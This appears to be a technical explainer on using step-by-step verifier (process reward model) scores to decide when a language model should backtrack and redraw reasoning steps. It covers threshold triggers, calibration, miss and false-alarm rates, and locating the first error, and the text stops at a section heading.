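# Using step-by-step verifier scores to decide when a language model should backtrack and try again

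## Steps, verifiers and the choice between reranking and backtracking

A large language model usually solves a hard problem in written steps, each building on the ones before it, so an early mistake can make every later step wrong. Backtracking with a step-by-step verifier can catch such errors while the model is still writing. The verifier, which is a second model or a program, scores each new step. If the score is poor, the software running the model deletes the latest steps and restarts the model from an earlier point. Reranking, an older and simpler method, lets the model write several complete solutions, scores them at the end and returns the best one. Both methods use extra computation while answering, and neither retrains the model.

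The *generator* is the language model that writes the steps. A *step* is a unit that receives its own score, such as a line of reasoning or an agent's action, and a *prefix* is the problem plus all the steps so far. A *verifier* is anything that scores a step, a prefix or a finished solution, whether it is a neural network or a calculator that checks sums. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) is a verifier trained to score finished solutions, and a *process reward model* (PRM) is one trained to score each step or prefix.

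The case for checking early rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each step has a 95% chance of being right, the errors are independent, and a single wrong step spoils the answer. All ten steps are then right with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. This falls to 36% for twenty steps and 8% for fifty. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes that with a constant error rate, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution, so step $t$ is the first wrong one here with probability $0.95^{t-1} \times 0.05$. When a ten-step solution fails, the first error comes at about step five on average, so discarding the whole solution typically throws away about four correct steps.

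Real errors cluster on hard problems, and a wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, since the model may correct it later or a second mistake may cancel it out. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that solutions which "veer off-course quickly become unrecoverable". That was a fair description of the GPT-3 models they studied, but it is less accurate for later models that have learned to reconsider their own work.

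### One problem, solved both ways

In one problem from that paper, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution takes three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each. Suppose the generator gets the first step right, miscalculates the second (8 × 12 = 86) and ends with 5.375 cookies per person.

*Best-of-N* deals with this by having the generator write N complete solutions independently and keeping the one with the highest score. With N = 3, the generator writes the failed solution and two more from scratch, for a total of nine steps and three verifier scores. If either new solution reaches 6 and the verifier ranks it first, the method returns the correct answer. This is *outcome-only reranking*, because the scores are used only to choose among finished solutions and never influence how the generator writes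 them.

*Backtracking* means dropping one or more of the latest steps and continuing from an earlier prefix. The verifier scores each step as it appears, giving "8 dozen" a high score and "86 cookies" a low one. Under a rule called the *trigger*, the low score stops generation. The software deletes the bad step, and the generator writes a replacement, called a *redraw*, from the same prefix. If the redraw gives 96, the last step completes the solution, for a total of four written steps, counting the deleted one, and four scores.

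The saving on three steps is small, but it grows quickly with length. If the verifier never errs and each step is right 95% of the time, solving a ten-step problem by writing whole solutions until one is right takes about 17 generated steps on average, while redrawing only the wrong steps takes about 10.5. For a fifty-step problem the figures are roughly 650 and 53. These are best-case numbers because they assume that each redraw has the same 95% chance of being right, whereas a generator that has written 8 × 12 = 86 may well repeat the error.

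They also assume a perfect verifier. Best-of-N can have an advantage when the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose the generator misreads the problem and starts with four dozen cookies. It then correctly calculates 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 / 16 = 3, and the answer is even a whole number. If the verifier accepts the misreading (a *miss*), redrawing the second or third step can't help, because every redraw starts from the same bad prefix. Best-of-N starts afresh each time, so another solution may start from the correct reading, though the verifier still has to score that solution higher.

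The opposite mistake is a *false alarm*, in which the verifier rejects a correct step. Backtracking creates many more chances for false alarms because the verifier makes a decision after every step. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently, a flawless ten-step solution has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Each time, the model has to redraw the step, and the replacement may be worse than the original.

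### What a step score means

Suppose the verifier gives "8 dozen" a score of 0.97. That could mean a 97% chance that the step is correct, or a 97% chance that a solution continuing from this point will end in the right answer. Researchers use step scores in both senses, and Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025) remark in *Reasoning Language Models* that the literature often blurs the corresponding terms, "reward model" and "value model".

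The second quantity, the *value of a prefix*, is the probability that a given generator, continuing from the prefix, reaches a correct answer. One can estimate it by having the generator finish the solution N times from the same prefix and dividing the number of correct attempts, K, by N. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that when N is small, repeating the procedure could easily give a different K. Value also depends on the generator, so a strong model and a weak one may have very different chances of success from the same prefix, whereas a step such as 8 × 12 = 96 is correct no matter what comes next.

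The two meanings differ most clearly when a valid step leads to a dead end. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. A player could also begin with 4 + 9 = 13. The sum is right and the move is legal, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot be combined to make 24. The step should therefore get the highest score for correctness, even though the resulting prefix has a value of zero.

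Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled steps once for being logically correct and once for being both correct and useful for reaching the answer. The two sets of labels agreed 56.9% of the time in the Game of 24 and 98.6% of the time on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems.

They then trained one verifier on step correctness and another on final answers only. Training on final answers produces an estimate of value. If seven of ten sampled solutions that share a prefix end correctly, the score that minimises the squared error on that prefix is 0.7. They used each verifier to rank 20 finished solutions and, separately, to guide generation. For guided generation, the generator proposed 20 candidates for each step, and they kept only the one with the highest score. The generator was Llama2-7B, a small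 model they had fine-tuned for each task.

| Problems solved | Correctness verifier | Value verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, ranking 20 finished solutions | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Game of 24, steering each step | 6.0% | 76.7% |
| GSM8K, ranking 20 finished solutions | 66.4% | 65.5% |
| GSM8K, steering each step | 66.8% | 55.9% |

The drop to 6.0% leaves accuracy below the 11% of Game of 24 problems that the same generator solved without a verifier. A likely explanation is that the two meanings nearly coincide only once a solution is finished. If every step is right, including the last line that claims to reach 24, the answer is right. Halfway through, a correctness verifier has no grounds for preferring a legal move that can still lead to 24 over one that can't.

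In the GSM8K rows, the correctness verifier steered the search better than the value verifier by 11 points, so value is not always the better thing to score. Most of that gap came from keeping a single candidate. When the search kept five or ten prefixes at each step, results with the two verifiers were within a point of each other.

Which steps trigger backtracking depends on whether the verifier's score measures correctness or value. A correctness score won't trigger backtracking at 4 + 9 = 13, however many continuations from that step fail. A low value score would, but it could also trigger backtracking from a correct step because the generator is bad at what comes next. A wrong step may keep a fairly high value if the generator often recovers from it.

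In practice, many verifiers mix step correctness with the chance of future success. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model should predict future success. Yet a common way to label training steps is to complete each prefix several times and check whether the answers are right, which trains the PRM to predict future success. According to *SCAN* (2025), a PRM trained this way estimates the chance of success for whichever model wrote the completions. Tran, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Frontier*, warn that a prefix can therefore score highly because a stronger model could have finished it, even though the generator in use probably can't. A PRM score is best treated as a rough estimate of either quantity until someone has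 checked it against that generator.

### From ranking to steering

Early work used these verifiers mostly for ranking. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues, at OpenAI, released GSM8K and trained outcome verifiers for it. Their generator wrote 100 solutions to each test problem and the verifier picked one. This improved results about as much as they would have expected from making the model 30 times larger. The verifier learned only from final answers, but it produced a score after every token (a word or piece of a word), because that worked better in the end than one score for the whole solution. Cobbe and colleagues used this running score to rank finished solutions.

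A year later, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared verifiers trained with outcome supervision (ORM) and process supervision (PRM). They asked people to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions. These human labels still mixed the two meanings somewhat, because a major mistake could be either a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo before reaching the right answer. When the verifiers chose among 96 solutions, final-answer error was nearly the same, at 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. The ORM's predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Yu and colleagues' later figures make this less surprising, since on GSM8K a correct step is nearly always useful.

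Uesato and colleagues also tried choosing after every step instead of at the end. This raised final-answer error by 1–2%, and they went back to ranking full solutions for their tests.

Human step labels made a larger difference on harder problems. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described rewarding each correct step instead of only the final answer, and reported better results than with outcome supervision. The accompanying dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human step labels. The main use was still to rank finished solutions. Using scores to steer generation became a serious alternative around the same time, in work by Yu and colleagues among others, and by 2026 Tran and colleagues described a family of methods that use PRM scores to decide which prefixes to extend. The results reported from 2021 to 2023 come from generators far weaker than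 current ones, so they help show where the ideas came from but are a poor guide to how much a verifier would add today.

### Backtracking that the model writes itself

Reasoning models, which learn to produce long working before they answer, also backtrack, but they do it in their own text. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts phrases such as "Wait, that's wrong" as backtracking. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) makes a finer distinction between checking a calculation without abandoning it and rejecting the current line of reasoning.

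When a model corrects itself, the same model makes the mistake, detects it and chooses what to do next. The rejected reasoning stays in the text and can influence what the model writes afterward. With an outside verifier, a separate score triggers backtracking, and the software removes the rejected steps, so the generator continues as if it had never written them. A system can use both methods, with a reasoning model as the generator correcting some of its own mistakes and the verifier's scores used to detect the rest.

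Studies report mixed results on how well models correct themselves without outside help. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight models wrote after reaching a first candidate answer and found that over 90% of these reflections merely confirmed the earlier answer, right or wrong. Because the measure compares successive candidate answers, it misses any mistakes a model fixed before giving its first one. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) similarly found that the checks the reasoning model QwQ made after answering corrected none of its wrong answers and turned three right ones wrong. In contrast, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports gains over ordinary prompting, most consistently on tasks where the result is easy to check.

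The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compares self-correction with and without external verification. Unaided self-correction has mixed results and is often harmful, while external verification improves on its baseline in every listed result. But the external results include sound verifiers, stronger sources of feedback, and oracle stopping rules. A trained PRM offers no such guarantee, so the comparison supports external verification in general more than it supports any particular step verifier.

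## When a step score stops a partial solution

Scores from trained verifiers separate right steps from wrong ones less cleanly than in the cookie problem, where the wrong step scored low and the right ones scored high. This makes a trigger harder to choose. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) shows a PRM giving a low score to a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23, and a high score to the claim that 481 is prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. Any trigger built on such scores will delete some good steps and keep some bad ones. Published triggers differ mainly in whether they compare a score with a fixed number, the previous score, the scores of the whole prefix or the scores of alternative steps.

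### A fixed threshold on the latest score

The simplest rule keeps a step if its score is at least a threshold δ and otherwise has the generator redraw it. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to small Llama models, with a 7-billion-parameter PRM from the Qwen family as the main verifier. The paper tested thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and reported results across the whole range instead of tuning one value in advance. When the system wrote a single solution per problem, accuracy and the number of redraws both rose steadily with the threshold.

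Under this rule, if a fraction A of the generator's draws pass, a step takes 1/A draws on average, so it takes two if half of them pass and ten if a tenth do. More computation therefore goes to steps where fewer draws pass, either because the step is hard or because the verifier is unreliable there.

A fixed threshold fails when the same score means different things on different problems. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several generators, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which solved only 5% of the problems in the hard part of the olympiad benchmark OlymMATH. On most of those problems, a perfectly accurate value score would start near zero, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject almost any first step, even a correct one. On an easy problem, the same threshold could accept a wrong step because the generator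 usually recovers from it.

A high score can also send a model back to an earlier idea. In *SmartSwitch*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models that drop promising ideas too early. When the model writes a phrase such as "Alternatively", a PRM scores the line of thought it has just left. If the score is above 0.7, the software deletes the start of the new idea and inserts a prompt to explore the old one further. An overly optimistic verifier therefore makes the system go back too often, rather than too rarely as it would if low scores triggered backtracking.

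### A drop from the previous score

A drop trigger subtracts the previous score from the latest one and makes the generator backtrack if the fall is too large. This suits hard problems, where a fall from 0.30 to 0.05 is large even though both scores are low. *Improving Test-Time Search for LLMs with Backtracking Against In-Context Value Verifiers* uses changes in a verifier's predicted chance of success to find the faulty part of a solution, then resamples only that part.

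The first step has no earlier score to compare with. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels training steps by their progress relative to the previous prefix, but uses an absolute threshold of 0.5 for first steps and for steps that follow a prefix with an estimated value of zero. It compares settings of the relative threshold by measuring how well the resulting process reward model guides a search that keeps the three best paths at each step.

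Noise is a bigger difficulty. Xiong and colleagues followed one Qwen3-14B solution whose estimated value fell from 0.891 to 0.188. The total drop was clear, but they couldn't statistically confirm a change at any single step. The average change was about −0.05, and they calculated that detecting a change of that size with 80% power would take about 1,600 completions from each of the two prefixes. With 16 completions each, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about 0.18, more than three times the average change. Across three generators and five benchmarks, 16 completions resolved between 2.3% and 24.0% of the changes between neighbouring prefixes.

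A trained verifier doesn't sample completions when it scores a step, so its scores have no sampling noise at run time. But its training labels may contain that noise, and subtracting one score from another combines any errors they don't share. A drop trigger also misses slow declines. For example, a score that falls from 0.9 to 0.2 in seven equal steps drops by only 0.1 each time.

One remedy is to measure the loss from the start of the problem. If $V_0$ is the generator's estimated chance of success before it writes anything, and $V_t$ is the estimate after step t, the barrier is

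$$V_t \le V_0(1-\tau).$$

With $V_0 = 0.891$ and τ = 0.30, a solution crosses the barrier once its value falls to 0.62. Xiong and colleagues used this rule to label training data for a small add-on to the generator. The trained add-on scores each step itself and accepts or rejects it by a fixed threshold. They labelled only the first clear crossing as a rejection, because later steps only inherit the low value. When they labelled every step below the barrier as bad, average accuracy with Qwen3-14B fell from 64.6% to 57.1%, and token use rose from 1.21 to 1.62 times that of a single unassisted solution.

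### Scores for the whole prefix

In the misread cookie problem, the arithmetic in 48 / 16 = 3 is correct, but the solution is already wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore assigns correctness to prefixes instead of isolated steps, and places the first error at the first prefix the verifier flags. Many verifiers still score steps one at a time, so a system has to combine the scores. *VersaPRM* (2025) lists the lowest score, the last score and the average as options. *ReProbe* (2025) describes using the lowest step score to rank finished solutions, but only the latest prefix score to guide a search.

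A fixed threshold on the lowest step score so far first stops the generator at the same step as an equal threshold on the latest score, because the minimum first falls below the threshold when a new step scores below it. The two rules differ only if the system keeps that step. The minimum then stays low and keeps triggering a stop, however good the later steps are, until the system removes the low-scoring step.

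Multiplying the scores takes account of many small doubts. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* scores a whole solution this way, and Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, give the product an exact meaning. Their verifier predicts h(k), the probability that step k puts the correct answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has done so. The chance that the solution is still sound after t steps is then

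$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(k)\bigr).$$

S(t) is meant to be the same kind of probability on every problem, so one threshold could in principle work for all of them. Zhang, Shan and colleagues pooled answers to different questions and sorted them by score. Correct answers were more concentrated near the top than with the other reward models they trained. They used the scores for ranking, search and training, so their results don't test a stopping threshold directly.

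A product trigger can stop a solution just because it is long. If every step scores 0.95, the product falls below 0.5 at the fourteenth step, although no step looks suspicious. That may be a fair estimate of the risk, but redrawing step fourteen does little to reduce it, because most of the risk comes from the first thirteen steps. Multiplication also makes no sense for value scores. If three successive prefixes each have a value of 0.8, the estimated chance of success hasn't changed, but the product is 0.51.

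In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for both the score of each step and the average score. Their system translates each step into formal logic, and an automated solver checks whether the conclusion follows. The score also reflects whether the step's assumptions have a basis in the problem. The system keeps a step only if it scores at least 0.8 and the average over the whole prefix is at least 0.5. They don't describe how they chose these thresholds, but the exact value of the step threshold probably matters less than it would for a neural verifier, because the two checks mostly give zero or one. With roughly equal weights, a step that fails either check scores well below 0.8.

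The second threshold, which applies to the average step score, has no effect while every kept step has scored 0.8 or more, because the average can't then be below 0.8. It takes effect only after the system has kept some failed steps because it found nothing better, and it can then reject good steps. For example, if the first two steps scored 0, a perfect third step raises the average to only 0.33, and redrawing that step can't raise it further.

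### A comparison with sibling steps

Sibling steps are alternatives drawn from the same prefix. To test its verifier, *R-PRM* (2025) uses a guided search that keeps the highest-scoring of N siblings at each step, as Yu and colleagues did with 20. This search has no threshold, so only N needs tuning. If the verifier scores everything too low on hard problems, the choice of sibling doesn't change, because the bias affects all siblings alike.

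The rule requires N draws at every step, including the easy ones. It also always keeps a candidate, even when all of them are wrong. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this by combining sibling comparisons with absolute thresholds. It selects a step when the action taken scored below a low threshold and some alternative scored above a high one. The method beat its baselines with both pairs of thresholds tested. The paper uses this rule to pick training examples from failed agent runs, but the same rule could trigger backtracking only when a better option is known.

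Ranking siblings requires finer distinctions than ranking unrelated prefixes. A verifier can look accurate on a mixed test set by separating easy problems from hard ones, or early steps from late ones, but neither ability helps when all candidates share a problem and a prefix. The differences between siblings may also be small. When Xiong and colleagues drew 27 usable candidates from one prefix and completed each 16 times, the median value was 0.938 and only two candidates were at or below 0.5. They concluded that a system should accept most steps immediately and replace the rare bad ones. Their add-on was trained partly on pairs of siblings, and leaving those pairs out lowered average accuracy by 6.1 points. With less careful training, comparing siblings can make results worse. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) attributes searches that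 perform worse than plain sampling to misranked candidates.

### What misses and false alarms do to the answer

For any trigger that accepts or rejects one step at a time, a short calculation shows how verifier errors affect the result. Let a fresh step be wrong with probability e. Let the verifier accept a wrong step with probability m (a miss) and reject a right one with probability f (a false alarm). A draw is then wrong and accepted with probability em, and right and accepted with probability (1 − e)(1 − f). The generator redraws until a step passes, so the step that stays is wrong with probability

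$$\frac{em}{em+(1-e)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose 5% of drawn steps are wrong (e = 0.05), and the verifier accepts 20% of wrong steps (m = 0.2) and rejects 10% of correct ones (f = 0.1). Then 1% of draws are wrong and accepted, and 85.5% are right and accepted, so about 1.2% of accepted steps are wrong. Ten steps in a row are right with probability $0.988^{10}$, or 89%, compared with 60% without a verifier. Each accepted step takes an average of 1/0.865 = 1.16 draws. This is a large improvement, although the verifier would look poor judged by its rejections alone. It rejects 9.5% of all draws wrongly and 4% rightly, so 70% of the steps it rejects are correct.

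| Step error rate e | Miss rate m | False-alarm rate f | Accepted steps that are wrong | Ten steps all right | Draws per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no verifier | no verifier | 5.0% | 60% | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 89% | 1.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 3.9% | 67% | 1.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.1% | 81% | 2.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5.3% | 58% | 1.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.2% | 13% | 1.82 |

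Raising the miss rate to 0.7 removes most of the gain. Raising the false-alarm rate to 0.5 nearly doubles the number of draws but still leaves ten-step success at 81%. Equivalently, the verifier multiplies the odds that a step is wrong, e/(1 − e), by m/(1 − f), which is 0.22 when m = 0.2 and f = 0.1. If the system rejects steps at random, m equals 1 − f, so the factor is 1 and redrawing does not make a step more likely to be correct.

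Xiong and colleagues tested random rejection as a control. With Qwen3-14B, it left average accuracy at 54.5%, the same as with no rejection, while their trained add-on reached 64.6%. With the other two generators, random rejection lowered accuracy by about four points in one case and raised it by about four points in the other. The add-on's benefit evidently comes from choosing which steps to reject.

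Rejecting a correct step usually does little harm, because the generator returns to a sound prefix and will probably write another good step. Accepting a wrong step leaves the error in the prefix, and a trigger that judges only the latest step may never flag it. This favours strict thresholds, as long as the generator often writes good steps and there is enough compute to resample.

The argument fails when correct steps are rare. Suppose only one draw in twenty contains the idea that a proof needs. With the same verifier, 81% of accepted steps are wrong, because many bad draws usually come before a good one and the verifier may accept any of them. If the system allows eight tries, the chance that at least one is right is 34%, and if the verifier rejects the only good draw, the system may never find the answer. Searches that permanently discard low-scoring prefixes run a similar risk. Tran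 and colleagues point out that noisy scores make these searches drop prefixes that could still have led to a correct solution.

It also fails when the verifier repeats its mistake. A PRM that gives a low score to a correct base-3 conversion will probably do so every time the generator writes it. If the false-alarm rate at that step is 0.99, more than half of the accepted steps are wrong, even though the generator gets the step right 95% of the time, and getting a step accepted takes about 51 tries. Something like this may have happened when Hu and colleagues tested backtracking on the reading-comprehension puzzles in LogiQA. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, backtracking cut the share of steps the solver couldn't verify from 46% to 16%, but final accuracy fell from 61.9% to 54.5%, possibly because the solver rejected sound everyday reasoning that was hard to put into formal logic.

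The table depends on the strong assumptions that redraws are independent, that e, m and f are the same at every step, that a single wrong step spoils the answer, and that there is no limit on tries. Suppose instead that nine steps of a ten-step solution never go wrong and the tenth goes wrong half the time. The expected number of errors is still 0.5 per solution, but the verifier now raises success from 50% to 82%, compared with 89% in the table.

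### Setting a threshold, and why it may not carry over

Raising the threshold lowers the miss rate m and raises the false-alarm rate f, and the best compromise depends on what the system does with the score. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) picked 0.8 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM by testing on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions with the first wrong step marked. It used the PRM to reward correct prefixes during training, where flagging an error too early does little harm because the rewarded steps are still correct. In backtracking, flagging too early deletes a good step. Even so, Uscidda and colleagues got their best single-solution results at 0.99 with what appears to be the same PRM, which makes sense if redraws take little compute.

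The best threshold also depended on the task. On MATH500, a strict threshold of 0.99 worked best when the system wrote one solution. Looser thresholds worked better when it wrote many and took a vote weighted by verifier scores, apparently because they left more variety among the answers. On harder problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition, 0.99 worked best regardless of how many solutions the system wrote.

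A score is *calibrated* if it matches real frequencies, so that among prefixes scored 0.7, about 70% of continuations end correctly. A fixed threshold needs calibrated scores if it is to mean the same thing everywhere, whereas choosing the best of several siblings only requires ranking them correctly. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found that PRMs tend to overestimate the chance of success, especially with weaker generators and with harder problems unlike the training data. A threshold tuned on a strong generator will therefore let through too many prefixes that lead to wrong answers when it is used with a weaker one.

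A threshold that works well for one generator can work poorly for another, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same. In the table, when the generator's step error rate rises from 5% to 20%, the share of accepted steps that are wrong rises from 1.2% to 5.3%.

One common repair is Platt scaling, which *EarlyEval* (2026) uses to decide when it can stop an agent's run early. It fits two numbers, a and b, on held-out runs and converts each raw score s to

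$$p=\sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(s)+b\bigr),$$

where logit(s) is the logarithm of the odds s/(1 − s) and σ converts log-odds back to a probability. With a = 1 and b = −1, for example, a raw score of 0.7 becomes 0.46. As long as a is positive, the order of the scores doesn't change. A single curve of this kind can't correct a verifier that is accurate on easy problems and overconfident on hard ones, since a raw 0.7 always becomes the same number. Park and colleagues found the related method of temperature scaling inadequate for PRMs. They instead retrained the PRM's output layer to predict several quantiles of the success probability, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. A cautious system can then use the low estimate, though a trigger based on it would also raise more false alarms.

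Another approach is to choose the threshold by its effect, regardless of what the number means. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) sets its threshold so that a model gives up on a chosen share of problems, and notes that this cut-off need not correspond to any particular true value. Xiong and colleagues trained a separate add-on for each generator and aimed to reject 17.8% of steps. On Qwen3-14B, raising the target from 17.8% to 30% used more tokens but left accuracy level. A fixed target can also reject many correct steps. If a generator makes errors in only 5% of steps, rejecting 17.8% means that at least 72% of the rejected steps are correct, even if the verifier catches every error.

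A threshold can also limit false alarms over a whole run instead of at each step. *StopLoss* (2026), a method for stopping agents that are likely to fail, takes the highest failure score from each of n successful past runs (the calibration runs) and sorts these scores from high to low. To stop at most a fraction ρ of these runs, it rounds ρn down to get b and sets the threshold just above the (b + 1)th score. With 90 successful runs and a 5% limit, b is 4, so the threshold goes just above the fifth-highest score. The method uses separate calibration runs for GPT and Claude agents. The limit holds exactly only for the calibration runs. For new runs, it is an estimate that depends on their similarity to the calibration runs.

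### When every redraw fails

If each draw passes with probability $A$, all $K$ tries fail with probability $(1-A)^K$. For the generator that errs in 5% of steps, eight failures in a row are almost impossible. For the generator that finds the right idea once in twenty draws, only 23.5% of draws pass, so all eight fail 12% of the time. That generator would need 12 tries for a 95% chance of an acceptance, and most of its accepted steps would still be wrong. A cap on tries therefore matters most on hard steps, where accepted steps are also least likely to be correct.

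Xiong and colleagues allow eight tries per step and 12 rejections per solution. If all eight tries fail, the system keeps the highest-scoring one, and after 12 rejections it accepts every later step. Steps can run to 2,048 tokens, so the rejected steps add at most about 24,600 tokens. Hu and colleagues allow two regenerations, after which their system also accepts the best candidate. Before each regeneration, it gives the generator a short account of what the solver found wrong, so the new attempt depends on the old one and may be more likely to fix the fault.

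If every candidate step scores below the threshold and the system keeps the best one anyway, it ranks the candidates against each other instead of applying the threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was too strict for the problem, since a correct step may still score highest. If all the candidates are wrong, the system continues from a wrong step that had already been rejected.

Uscidda and colleagues compared keeping the best candidate with three alternatives, allowing up to 32 tries per step. The system could stop and return a default answer such as "I don't know", delete the previous step as well and redo it, or restart the whole solution. To prevent endless loops, they limited the last two, normally to eight uses per solution. With a threshold of 0.99 on MATH500, going back one more step was more accurate than restarting and used fewer tokens. Stopping and keeping the best candidate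 both used even fewer tokens but were less accurate. Repeated rejection can therefore be evidence of an error in an earlier step, which redrawing the current step cannot fix.

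## Finding the step to return to and drawing a new one

When redraws keep failing because an earlier step was wrong, the system has to find that step. Suppose a shop takes 20% off a €50 coat and then another 10% off the reduced price. A solution states the price in step 1, wrongly adds the discounts to get 30% in step 2, takes 30% of 50 to get 15 in step 3, and arrives at €35 in step 4. In step 5 the generator checks its result by taking 10% off €40, which gives €36 and contradicts step 4. A verifier that missed the error in step 2 may give its first low score to step 5, even though only step 5 applies the second discount correctly. Redrawing step 5 can then remove the contradiction without fixing step 2.

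### Going back too far or not far enough

Suppose a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 4 and its score falls at step 7. As before, fresh steps are right 95% of the time and one wrong step spoils the answer. Restarting at step 4 leaves seven steps to write, so the chance of a right answer is $0.95^7$, or 70%. Starting over from step 1 adds three more steps and lowers the chance to 60%. Restarting at step 5, 6 or 7 lowers it to zero, because the wrong step 4 stays in the prefix. In this example, going back three steps too far is therefore much less harmful than stopping one step short.

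This favours going back further than may be necessary, unless an early step was hard to find. If step 2 contains an idea the generator produces once in twenty draws, starting over cuts the chance of success to about 3%, compared with 70% when restarting at step 4.

When a system doesn't go back far enough, the result is usually called *error propagation*. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), four language models graded three other models' solutions to AIME competition problems. Among failures of self-monitoring, long reasoning from an uncorrected false premise was by far the most common, and the graders rated most cases of it fatal.

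### An early test with known error locations

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested the ability to find a mistake separately from the ability to fix it once someone has pointed it out. Earlier work on self-correction had measured the two together. The paper's dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model of the time. The tasks were sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order (known as Dyck languages). For the first four tasks, at least three people read each solution and stopped at the first wrong step. They agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. A program labelled most of the bracket solutions.

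The generator wrote each original solution at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next token. The software then deleted the first wrong step and everything after it, and the generator redrew that step at temperature 1, where it samples tokens according to its own probabilities. The new step often matched the original, so the software tried up to eight times to get a different one. The generator then wrote the remaining steps at temperature 0. As a control, Tyen and colleagues ran the same procedure from randomly chosen steps instead of the first wrong one.

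| Task (average number of steps) | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting (11.7) | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Shuffled objects (5.4) | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction (8.3) | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic (5.0) | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
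| Brackets (24.5) | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Knowing the true location of the mistake roughly doubled the number of repairs in most tasks and more than tripled it for brackets, where solutions were longest. Random restarts probably worked as well as they did because a random guess often hits the mistaken step in a five-step solution, and because restarting anywhere before the mistake also deletes it.

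Even when given the true location of the mistake, the procedure lost some right answers, because a solution can contain a mistake and still end correctly. In one word-sorting example, the model leaves "hypochlorite" out of its running order at step 4 but lists all four words correctly at the end. Restarting from step 4 could replace that correct answer with a wrong one. The loss figures are rough because most tasks had only 45 solutions with right answers. For example, the 11.1% loss for word sorting is five solutions.

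Whether backtracking helps therefore depends on how often the generator's first answer is right. For shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues calculated that backtracking would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. The same rates imply that it lowers accuracy when the generator starts above about 87%, and the rates for word sorting imply a threshold of about 68%. If the generator is usually right, the verifier needs to tell harmful mistakes from harmless ones.

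They also simulated locators that gave the true location in a set share of cases and a wrong one otherwise. On most tasks, the percentage of wrong answers fixed exceeded the percentage of right answers lost once the locator was about 60–70% accurate. This threshold is only a rough guide, because even random restarts fixed a larger percentage of wrong answers than they lost of right ones in three of the five tasks, and comparing the percentages ignores how many right and wrong answers there were.

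No real locator they tried was that accurate across the tasks. They trained a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Otter, on four tasks at a time and tested it on the fifth, where it gave the right location for 6% to 38% of solutions. It beat the large PaLM model, which was only prompted, on four of the five tasks. GPT-4, the best of the five models they prompted, reached 53% overall when it judged one step at a time. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reused the word-sorting solutions to test newer models.

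### How well newer models find the first error

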